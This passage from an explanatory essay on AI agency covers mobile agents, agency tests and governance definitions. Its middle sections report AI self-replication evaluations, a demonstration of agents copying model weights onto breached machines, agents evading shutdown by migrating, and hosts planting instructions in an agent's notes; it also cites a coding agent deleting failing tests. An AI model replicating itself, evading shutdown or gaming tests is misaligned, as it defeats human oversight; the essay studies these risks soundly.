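Many researchers looked for a "killer application", something useful that only mobile agents could do. Carzaniga and colleagues thought this search was misguided. They agreed with Colin Harrison and others, who had argued in an early paper that other methods could do anything mobile agents could. On this view, a mobile agent is worth using only if it is faster, cheaper or more flexible by enough to justify the extra trouble.

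*Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 2004) gives ten reasons why mobile agents failed, based largely on Vigna's experience of building such systems. The agents generally performed worse than simpler methods. They were hard to design, write and test, because they might visit computers in an unpredictable order and encounter programs their developers had never seen. They also needed special software on every computer they might visit, and a common vocabulary for dealing with whatever they found there.

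For the traveller's flight search to work, every airline would have had to install a Telescript engine, agree on how to describe a flight, and accept programs written by strangers. An airline that put its timetable on a website needed none of this. Carzaniga and colleagues add that once people had good search engines, most notably Google, using mobile agents to search for information wasn't worth the effort.

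Simpler kinds of mobile code did much better. For example, a web browser downloads programs to run parts of a page, but they run only on that computer and don't move on to another. *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* (Kotz, Gray and Rus, 2002) reported on a discussion among researchers and concluded that the field should turn to mobile code in all its forms. The main international conference on mobile agents met for the last time that year.

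Roth (2004), in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents*, observed that malware was the only widespread form of mobile agent. He traced the principle to experimental "worm" programs at Xerox in 1982, which were inspired by a 1975 science fiction novel. Vigna also listed the resemblance to worms among his ten reasons, since a network that lets benign agents start themselves on new computers could help malicious ones do the same. A worm has an advantage over the flight-search program because it exploits a security flaw and doesn't need the host's permission.

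Vigna co-wrote all three papers that supply most of this explanation, and Carzaniga and colleagues describe theirs as partly a collection of personal opinions. But these researchers specialized in mobile code and were explaining why its most ambitious form had failed, so they had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Their network example also shows that they still saw some value in the idea.

### The host that can read its visitor

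Two of Vigna's reasons concern the need to trust every computer that runs a mobile agent, a problem that ordinary programs mostly avoid. The host needs the agent's code and data in a form it can process, so the host's owner can normally read both.

Suppose a shopping agent carries the £70 price quoted by the first shop and the £100 limit its owner is willing to pay. The second shop would have asked for £50, but its computer reads these figures and quotes £69. The shop could also change the recorded £70 to £170 and quote £99. Vigna called this sort of tampering "brainwashing" and thought it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to detect and prevent. People may also wrongly blame the agent's owner or developer for what the altered agent does, because it still carries their identity.

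Secrets are just as hard to protect. An agent that signs a contract away from home needs a private key, and the host can copy the key. The agent could send each contract home for signature instead, but it would then lose much of the independence it was sent out for. Researchers had proposed ways for a host to run an encrypted function without being able to understand it, but in 2004 Vigna knew of no practical use of them. Lange suggested that parties who don't trust one another could let their agents meet on a computer they all trust. This could work for a negotiation, but it rules out visiting computers whose owners are unknown.

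Hosts need protection from agents too. Nwana mentioned that an agent might enter an endless loop and use up all of a computer's processing time. Telescript agents couldn't write to a computer's memory or disk, which made them safer than viruses, but he said the thought of agents moving in and out of his company's network still sent "shivers up many spines". It is much easier to limit what an agent can do than what a host can do, because the host controls the machine.

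### What moves in a language-model agent

A language-model agent's scaffold, notes and task records are easy to move between computers, but its model weights usually aren't. Suppose a coding agent has a 10 MB scaffold, 1 MB of notes and task records, and a model with 500 billion weights that take up one byte each. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the scaffold, notes and records would arrive in about a tenth of a second. The 500 GB of weights would take more than an hour, and the destination would need enough specialised hardware to run the model.

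In many products, the weights therefore stay with a provider, and the scaffold calls the model over the network. In Fuggetta and colleagues' terms, the weights are a resource that stays in one place while the rest of the agent uses it remotely. The user could move the scaffold, notes and records from a laptop to a rented server mid-task, and the scaffold would keep calling the same weights.

This is closer to weak mobility than to strong mobility, because the scaffold starts afresh on the server. It still works well, since the record already contains most of what the model needs to choose its next step. A programmer using Aglets had to decide what to save before each move, whereas a language-model agent's scaffold keeps such a record anyway. However, the record can be misleading after a move. If the agent started a test database on the laptop, the record will still show it running, but the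 server won't have one.

The server's owner can also read the record and alter the notes, so the problem of the untrusted host remains. The owner could copy a password from the record, or add an instruction to skip the security checks to the notes. If the model runs elsewhere, its provider receives the record too.

Moving an agent differs from copying it and from calling a remote service. Fuggetta and colleagues use the term "remote cloning" for making a copy elsewhere while the original keeps running. In a call to a remote service, only requests and replies cross the network. On ordinary computers, moving a program means copying it and then removing the original, so a failure at the wrong moment could leave two copies doing the same job, and both could send the same payment. Whether the two would be the same agent depends on how one counts agents.

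### Tests of self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself to new computers without help would be much closer to a worm than to a Telescript agent. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests for the skills this would require. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) shows that the success rate on these tests rose greatly between 2023 and 2025, from under 5% to over 60% according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

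The AI Security Institute tests the component skills separately, in a closed environment, and where possible with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that models could copy themselves across the Internet that often. The Institute reasons that a model probably can't replicate unless it can do all the components, and that even a model that can do them all might not manage the whole process.

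Completing the whole process of replication is harder than completing any single step. If replication took four independent steps, and a model succeeded at each one 60% of the time with no retries, it would complete all four only 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time. Real steps also differ in difficulty. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models were strongest at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep their access. The institute, as quoted by Transformer, judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". It had no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously.

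That judgement is now almost a year old. By May 2026, agents in a controlled demonstration had broken into test computers, copied a model's weights onto them and started working copies. This is stronger evidence than success on separate components, because the agents carried out several steps in sequence. But the test computers had known types of security flaw. Researchers had also given the agents the replication task, so the demonstration is better evidence of what such agents can do than of how they would act unprompted.

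The size and location of the weights matter here as well. An agent that calls a provider's model can copy its scaffold and notes but not the weights, which the provider holds. Its copies would depend on the same provider unless they could use another model, such as one whose weights anyone can download.

### Recall and shutdown

Lange included resistance to shutdown among the advantages of mobile agents. When a computer was about to shut down, the system would warn all the agents running on it and give them time to move to another computer and continue. This is useful if the cause is a power cut, but if the owner is shutting the computer down because an agent on it is doing damage, the warning gives that agent time to move too.

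Even harmless agents are harder to manage once they can move. Carzaniga and colleagues ask how anyone could update an obsolete agent running at an unknown location. A company that finds a fault in an ordinary server program knows which computers to repair, but to fix a mobile agent it must first find the agent and then get the cooperation of whoever owns the computer it has reached.

| What the agent does | What someone must find to stop it |
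|---|---|
| Moves to another computer | Its present location |
| Copies itself | Every copy, including copies of copies |
| Calls a model on a provider's computers | The scaffold, or the account it uses to call the model |

Designers can make mobile agents easier to recall by having another program move them. Fuggetta and colleagues distinguish agents that choose when and where to move from agents that another program moves, such as a manager in charge of several roaming agents. A manager that always knew where its agents were could order them all to return. This would help less if a hostile host had altered an agent, since the host could also ignore the order.

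Providers of large models have a simpler way to stop agents that depend on those models. They can refuse further calls from an account, which stops every scaffold using that account, whatever computer it runs on. This fails if the scaffold can switch to another account or model, and it doesn't work on an agent that has its own copy of the weights.

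## Can we test whether a system is an agent?

So far, deciding whether a program is an agent has meant judging it against a definition. Franklin and Graesser did this when they accepted the thermostat and rejected the payroll program. From 2018, researchers, many at DeepMind, proposed tests that replace some of this judgement with a calculation or an experiment. Most of these tests start from an idea of Daniel Dennett's.

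### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes several ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know of the thing's construction. In the design stance, we assume that it works as its designer intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what makes sense given them. Dennett calls anything we can predict this way an intentional system.

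Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist John McCarthy on when it makes sense to ascribe beliefs to a machine. McCarthy thought it legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it. He added that ascribing beliefs is perhaps never logically required, even for people. It is easiest with machines we understand well, such as thermostats, but most useful with machines we understand only partly.

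Ascribing beliefs to Shoham's light switch is easy but useless, because it predicts nothing that we can't predict from knowing that flicking the switch closes a circuit. Wooldridge and Jennings mention a doctoral thesis by Seel showing that even very simple automata have consistent intentional descriptions. A test for agency therefore has to check whether an intentional description is better than the alternatives, not just whether it fits.

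### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a probability. It describes a device by a rule mapping its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues.

They take three examples from Dennett. A falling stone follows a parabola, and saying that it "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain that shape. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

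To run the test, an observer records what a system does and works out how probable that behaviour would be if the system were an agent, and how probable if it were a device. Each figure is a weighted average over many possible goals or many possible rules. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})\,P(\text{device})}$$

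Orseau and colleagues give both hypotheses a prior probability of ½. Suppose the behaviour has a probability of 0.01 if the system is an agent and 0.001 if it is a device. Then the result is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.001 \times 0.5} \approx 0.91$$

Both likelihoods are small because any exact sequence of actions is improbable, but the strength of the evidence depends only on their ratio. The conclusion also depends on the prior. An observer who started out only 1% confident that the system was an agent would be about 9% confident after seeing the same evidence.

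They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle responded only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, it was heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. The test also classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because that balloon was hard to reach at all. When it ran in circles, the test classified it as a device.

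Two of the results show how much depends on the hypotheses. A triangle that followed the walls was also classified as a device, although Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls". Avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals they allowed, so the agent hypothesis couldn't include it. A triangle that moved at random got a 92% probability of being a device, even though both hypotheses predicted its path badly, because the calculation can't reject both.

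The test also faces a theoretical difficulty, because a program that plans how to reach a goal is itself a rule that maps inputs to outputs. If the observer counts every possible program as a device and gives shorter programs more weight, the device hypothesis can include the planner with a fixed number of extra bits. The evidence for agency could then never exceed that fixed amount, however long the observer watched. One suggested remedy is to penalise programs for their running time as well as their length.

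### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that a test based only on what a system actually does may mistake an accident for a goal. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water. They also point out that the description of a single yes-or-no choice is already so short that attributing a goal to the system can't shorten it.

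Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with this probability:

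$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

If the mouse chooses left, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.3, so it should go right. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, the mouse should switch to going left. It should also switch if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

Kenton and colleagues represent this as a causal graph. In the lower layer, arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a "mechanism" above it: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, and the usual location of the cheese. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed. If the decision rule changes in response, the experimenter draws an arrow to it from the mechanism that was changed.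 The mouse's graph has such arrows from both the ice and the cheese, while the rock's graph has neither.

Two further experiments show what the mouse is after:

- The experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse should then stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
- The experimenter makes the mouse's choice have no effect on its position. If the mouse still changed its choice whenever the cheese moved, it couldn't be doing so in order to get the cheese.

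Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on how much of the system we include. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does adapt and counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues also say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't. They consider this important because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

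The test gives the same two results for a payroll program as for the thermostat. If the bank began to treat every payment as a debit, the program would keep taking money from the staff, but a programmer who knew about the change would have written it differently. So this test doesn't separate the two, whereas Franklin and Graesser do. Including the design process also makes the test very broad. A toolmaker would have shaped a hammer differently if nails behaved differently, but that is a fact about the toolmaker and hardly makes the hammer an agent.

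Language models are easier to test than thermostats, because a tester can tell them in words that the world has changed. Suppose a user tells a coding agent that the "clean" command in this project deletes source files as well as temporary ones. If the agent stops using the command, it has adapted without any change to its weights. A sceptic could reply that its policy is the same fixed function as before and has only received a different input.

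Even a chatbot might pass the test, since it may leave out tables if a user says that someone will read its answer aloud. To check this, as the mouse's second experiment suggests, the user could add that nobody will ever hear or see the answer. If the chatbot still left out the tables, it would probably be responding to the words "read aloud" and not to any effect on a listener.

Kenton and colleagues developed the test partly to correct safety analyses. One proposal was to reward a recommendation system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that the system would have no incentive to change the real user's opinions. But developers commonly build such a model from past clicks. If people reacted differently to what they saw, the model would be different, and so would the system's recommendations. By the causal test, the system would then be influencing people's opinions in a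 goal-directed way. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the same causal idea under the name "functional agency", which concerns how a system functions, not whether it has experiences.

### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

The causal test gives a yes or a no, but some behaviour is only partly goal-directed. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for it. A system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming it pursues that thing helps to predict what it does. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

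$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{*}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy and $U$ is a utility function, which gives a value to each outcome. The sum covers every decision $D$. $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before deciding, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has. Each $\pi^{*}$ models how a system pursuing $U$ would behave at a given level of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula measures how much better the best of these models predicts the system's decisions than assuming that every option is equally likely.

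Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choices is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

Guessing evenly gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

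A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They mention that the mouse's score could be made negative instead. A system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect, so a thermostat wired to a neighbour's radiators would have no goal-directedness towards the temperature of its own room.

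One experiment scored policies that were ideal for reaching a goal area on a small grid with a cliff. The score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square, 16.8 when it covered three squares and 18.9 when it covered four. A bigger target is easier to reach, so success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at it. When the calculation searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its behavior better.

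This freedom to choose the goal is the measure's main weakness. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score if its "goal" is to perform exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. For a coding agent, it would make more sense to measure goal-directedness towards results, such as whether the tests pass or which files exist afterwards.

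The score also applies only to the situations tested. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always goes right looks just as goal-directed as one that follows the smell. Moving the cheese, as in the causal test, would show the difference between them.

### Do language models try as hard as they can?

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time may be half-hearted, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

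$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement was slightly wrong. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well the model could estimate one block's height in a separate task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well every time. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm, and the model's actual ones 17 cm, the model's score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) ≈ 0.67.

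Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but continued without taking more. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and they ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

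All eight models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out the reasoning models of the time because these often made up the environment's replies. We can therefore infer little about current agents from the results. The method still seems useful, but a low score has more than one explanation. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, it may have stopped measuring because it was pursuing brevity. It would then be less directed towards the user's goal without being any less of an agent.

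A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), examines both an agent's behaviour and its model's internal activity. The agent coped with tasks that required intermediate goals and with changes to its environment that left the task equally hard. Task difficulty and irrelevant cues that resembled goals did affect its behaviour. The study also uses probes, which read information from the model's internal activity, to test whether the model represents goal-relevant information before and after it reasons. Such evidence could help to rule out accidental success like the rock's. But a model may contain information that it doesn't use, so the evidence would be more convincing if altering the information also changed what the agent did.

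### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that measuring a system's agency requires first making four choices, which together form a reference frame. Franklin and Graesser had already made agency depend on the system's environment, but Abel and colleagues make it depend on the observer's decisions too. The right-hand column applies the four choices to a thermostat.

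| Choice | Possible answers for a thermostat |
|---|---|
| Where the boundary is | The box on the wall, or the box and the heater |
| Which causes to include when looking for the source of an action | Only the temperature and the switch, or also the person who set the dial |
| What counts as a meaningful goal | Any goal that fits its behaviour, or only one that helps to predict it |
| What counts as adapting | Any change in output, or only a change in the rule that produces the output |

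The third choice is probably the most important, because any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues note that a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A thermostat stuck at 20°C could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C. We need some further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless, and we can't get it from the rock's behaviour.

These tests can give different answers when the frame changes, as their designers acknowledge. Orseau and colleagues call theirs a relative definition of agency, and the probability they assign to a system being an agent depends on the observer's prior beliefs. Kenton and colleagues say that their results depend on which variables the model includes. For example, they analyse a learning system with an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which rates them. The two are separate agents in a detailed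 graph but a single agent in a coarser one.

A measurement can be relative and still be useful. A passenger walking through a train moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and perhaps 205 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Similarly, both verdicts on the thermostat are informative. From "not an agent", we can correctly predict that the device will fail if someone alters the heater, and from "an agent, with its designers", we can correctly infer that somebody built it for a purpose. But nobody has a rule for converting between verdicts about agency, as physics has for speeds. Abel and colleagues say they don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof of their claim.

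They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument shows only that an observer has to choose, not that all the choices are equally good. They themselves suggest, following Dennett, that researchers might choose frames by how well each one predicts or explains. By that standard, a frame that gives the rock the goal of convincing observers is a bad choice because it predicts nothing that physics doesn't.

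Abel and colleagues start from the conditions for agency set out by Barandiaran and colleagues, but change one of them. The original condition required an agent to separate itself from its surroundings, as a bacterium does with its membrane. Abel and colleagues have the observer choose the boundary. Someone who holds the original view could accept this for artefacts such as thermostats, but say that a bacterium's boundary is a fact about the bacterium. AI systems are artefacts too, so this distinction would not give them an absolute test.

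So the tests can still be useful even though their results depend on the chosen frame. In practice, an evaluator might choose the frame after seeing the results to get the verdict they wanted. They can reduce this risk by fixing the boundary and the candidate goals beforehand, then repeating the test with other reasonable choices. If a coding agent seems to aim to pass software tests whether the boundary surrounds the model alone or the model with its scaffold, the finding doesn't depend on which of those boundaries the evaluator chose.

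### Properties the tests don't require

None of these tests requires a system to learn after deployment. The agents-and-devices test uses only a record of behaviour, so a triangle that follows a hand-written plan to the magenta balloon gets the same result as one that learned the route. MEG applies to a fixed policy. The causal test does require adaptation, but this can happen during design or training, or when a user tells the system what has changed.

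They don't require distribution either, since nothing in the formulas refers to hardware. If an engineer spread the triangle's program over two computers and it took the same path, its probability of being an agent would not change. The triangle and the mouse also pass without exchanging messages with another agent. They move only around a grid and don't have to transfer themselves to another computer.

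A system doesn't have to be free from intervention to count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies a system as an agent even though a human can override its decisions, because the system adapts those decisions to the way the human overrides them.

The causal test can miscount agents. When a person and a robot have identical goals, the method assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error and hope to correct it. Until they do, a fleet of coding agents with one shared goal could pass the test as a single agent, regardless of its size.

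## Which systems count as agents in safety research and in law?

Writers on AI safety and governance usually need a quicker test than a causal experiment. They want to know which systems could do harm that nobody intended or noticed in time, so they list the properties that make a system hard to oversee and assess how much of each a given system has.

### Four lists of properties

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They chose four properties that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

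- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it. A user who asks a coding agent to make the tests pass may not foresee that it will delete the ones that fail.
- directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no person in between who could catch a mistake.
- goal-directedness: it behaves as if someone had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective, and it may improve the measurement in ways nobody wanted.
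- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another, or it makes predictions far into the future, so harm may appear long after the step that caused it.

To write a literature review with a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. That saves work, but the person no longer decides which papers matter.

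*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines "agenticness" as the degree to which a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments ...". The definition has four components. Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. Environmental complexity is higher for a program that plays any board game well than for one that plays only chess. Adaptability is the ability to handle the unexpected, which rule-based customer-service software mostly lacks. Independent execution is how reliably the system succeeds without a person stepping in.

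These components identify systems that people will give real work to. In one hypothetical example, a user wants supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake, but the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund.

The two lists can rank the same system differently. An agent that has access to a company's bank account but fails at most of its tasks would score high on directness of impact in Chan and colleagues' list, but low on independent execution in Shavit and colleagues' list, because that component counts only success. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from performance, but they define it in terms of achieving goals, which makes the two hard to separate.

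Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science and settle on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings, and generality is how many domains it can work in. They apply the four properties to AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and a Waymo self-driving car. These systems would be hard to compare on a single scale, since AlphaGo plays Go superbly but does nothing else. Their claim that autonomy is a key property of all seven definitions seems too strong, because one of the seven, Russell and Norvig's, covers a pocket calculator.

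Brinnae Bent of Duke University gives the fourth list in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. It has five dimensions, each with a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. A standard robot vacuum cleaner reaches the threshold level for environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour. It is intermediate in autonomy because it recovers from simple errors and returns to its charger. It is also intermediate in temporal coherence because it stores maps and the charger's location. It is weakest in learning and adaptation because it cannot improve with experience.

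The properties overlap, so the table matches them only roughly.

| What the property picks out | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with no person in between | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Works out its own method | Underspecification | Adaptability | Autonomy | Goal-directed behaviour |
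| Pursues objectives, including hard ones | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Holds a long task together | Long-term planning | Environmental complexity | None | Temporal coherence |
| Handles varied tasks or surroundings | None | Goal and environmental complexity | Generality | Environmental interaction |
| Changes its surroundings | Directness of impact | None | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
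| Improves with experience | None | None | None | Learning and adaptation |

Of the five labels, only autonomy appears in some form in all four lists. Chan and colleagues still distinguish autonomy from agency. They say many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because their actions affect only the product they are making. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes the two differently, describing an agentic system as one that pursues an objective by manipulating its environment and an autonomous system as one that is free to act without full human supervision.

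Intelligence appears in the lists only as separate abilities, such as planning, adaptability and learning. None of the lists includes distribution, which makes sense if spreading a program over more computers leaves its abilities unchanged. Mobility is also missing, although *Risk Sources* includes self-proliferation, which is closely related, among the risks of agentic systems.

The lack of a multi-agent property matters more, because it leaves out the risks that only groups of agents have. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss collusion and coordination failures, but as problems between agents, not as a dimension of any single agent.

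### Has the word "agent" lost its meaning?

Bent thinks "agent" now covers too much to be useful. She first cites two papers from one AI conference, both with "agents" in their titles. In one, the agents are language models connected in a hierarchical framework to make medical decisions. In the other, they learn tasks such as hide and seek through reinforcement learning. A benchmark for one kind would be of little use for evaluating the other, yet a search for "agent benchmarks" would return benchmarks for both.

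She also worries about definitions outside research, where companies and newspapers each have their own and policymakers pick up whichever they meet first. One advocacy group split the idea of an agent into "agenticity", which is roughly Shavit and colleagues' agenticness, and "agentiality", which is how far a system has authority to represent its user. Writers on public policy have already cited this distinction.

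Users are confused too. Lassiter and Bent describe a study in which people weren't sure what an agent could do or when they needed to take over. Some hesitated to type a request because they didn't know how far the agent would go with it.

The problem is more pressing because so much is being written about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that more than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

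Bent's remedy is to set three minimum requirements. First, an agent must change its environment in a lasting way that others can observe. Second, it must pursue goals through several steps of planning and action, adapting to circumstances. Third, it must keep a record of its environment's state that persists between interactions. Only systems that meet all three get a rating on the five dimensions.

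### The case for degrees without a threshold

Shavit and colleagues saw no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4. They expected progress along every dimension, so a definition that excluded the models of 2023 might soon have covered their successors without anyone deciding that it should. Chan and colleagues also avoid a yes-or-no definition, but because academic fields understand agency in so many ways that people who discuss it often confuse or contradict one another. Their *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes systems as having relatively high or low degrees of agency. Image classifiers have a low degree, and a language model that can plan and book a holiday has a high one.

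Treating agency as a matter of degree also helps match oversight to the system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that applying one standard to very different agents would burden harmless ones and leave gaps in the oversight of dangerous ones. An agent that only carries out a fixed workflow may need little supervision, while one that chooses its own actions may need testing and monitoring.

Still, anyone who compiles a list of agents has to leave something out. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) used Chan and colleagues' four properties rather than choosing between definitions. It covers systems that show a combination of these properties "to some significant degree", but nobody has quantified that threshold. The next edition of the index required systems to meet three categories of criteria.

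The two sides are therefore fairly close. Bent accepts degrees of agency above her minimum, and people who prefer degrees end up setting a minimum for yes-or-no decisions. A threshold seems right for deciding whether a system belongs in a register or needs a certain test. Degrees are more useful for deciding how closely to supervise it, since two systems just above the threshold may otherwise have little in common.

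Bent considers three other objections. Strict definitions might exclude interesting research, but she replies that her scheme stays flexible because it grades systems above the minimum. Five dimensions might oversimplify complicated systems, but she says others can add more. A large field might ignore new terminology, but she argues that nobody needs to enforce the scheme if researchers find it useful. This last answer is the weakest, because researchers in the 1990s also had useful schemes and the use of the word "agent" kept spreading.

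### What Bent excludes

Bent names three classes of system that don't qualify as agents. Simple chatbots have no meaningful effect on their environment and keep no lasting state. Basic classifiers turn an input into an output and stop. Static expert systems give predefined responses and don't learn.

Her reason for excluding expert systems doesn't fit the rest of her scheme. Learning is one of the five dimensions but not one of the three minimum requirements, and the robot vacuum qualifies although it can't learn. A better reason would be that a typical expert system leaves every action to a person. By that reasoning, an expert system that controlled equipment directly might qualify as an agent.

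Bent's requirement that goals adapt to the environment rather than stay fixed raises a similar difficulty, because the vacuum cleaner has one objective, a clean floor. She must mean that its route and smaller aims can change, which is an easier requirement to satisfy.

Her threshold is also lower in some cases than that of Chan and colleagues. Her examples of the lowest level of agenticness include a factory arm that finds parts and picks them up from predefined places, which looks much like the factory robots that they say have no agency.

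Bent treats language models with tools and recommendation systems as edge cases. A language model with tools may qualify as an agent if its tools have a real effect, it keeps a clear representation of the situation, and it does more than match patterns. A recommendation system that remembers each user and changes what people do might also qualify, but most wouldn't. So of two products built in much the same way, one can count as an agent and the other not.

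Lassiter and Bent look for ways to measure the five dimensions, so that ratings depend less on opinion. One measure of environmental interaction is an agent's average score over several attempts to reach a place. A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, so taking the shortest route scores 1. If a robot takes a 15-metre route to the kitchen when the shortest is 10 metres, and then fails to find the bedroom, its average score is (10/15 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.33.

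Another measure, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and 0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. A coding agent that made the best use of a tool in seven out of ten opportunities, misused a tool once and ignored a better one twice would score (7 − 1 − 1)/10 = 0.5.

Such scores make it easier to compare systems, but they don't show where the threshold lies. A robot that always gets lost scores 0 for navigation, but it may still plan, act and keep a map, though badly.

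### Could a powerful AI avoid being an agent?

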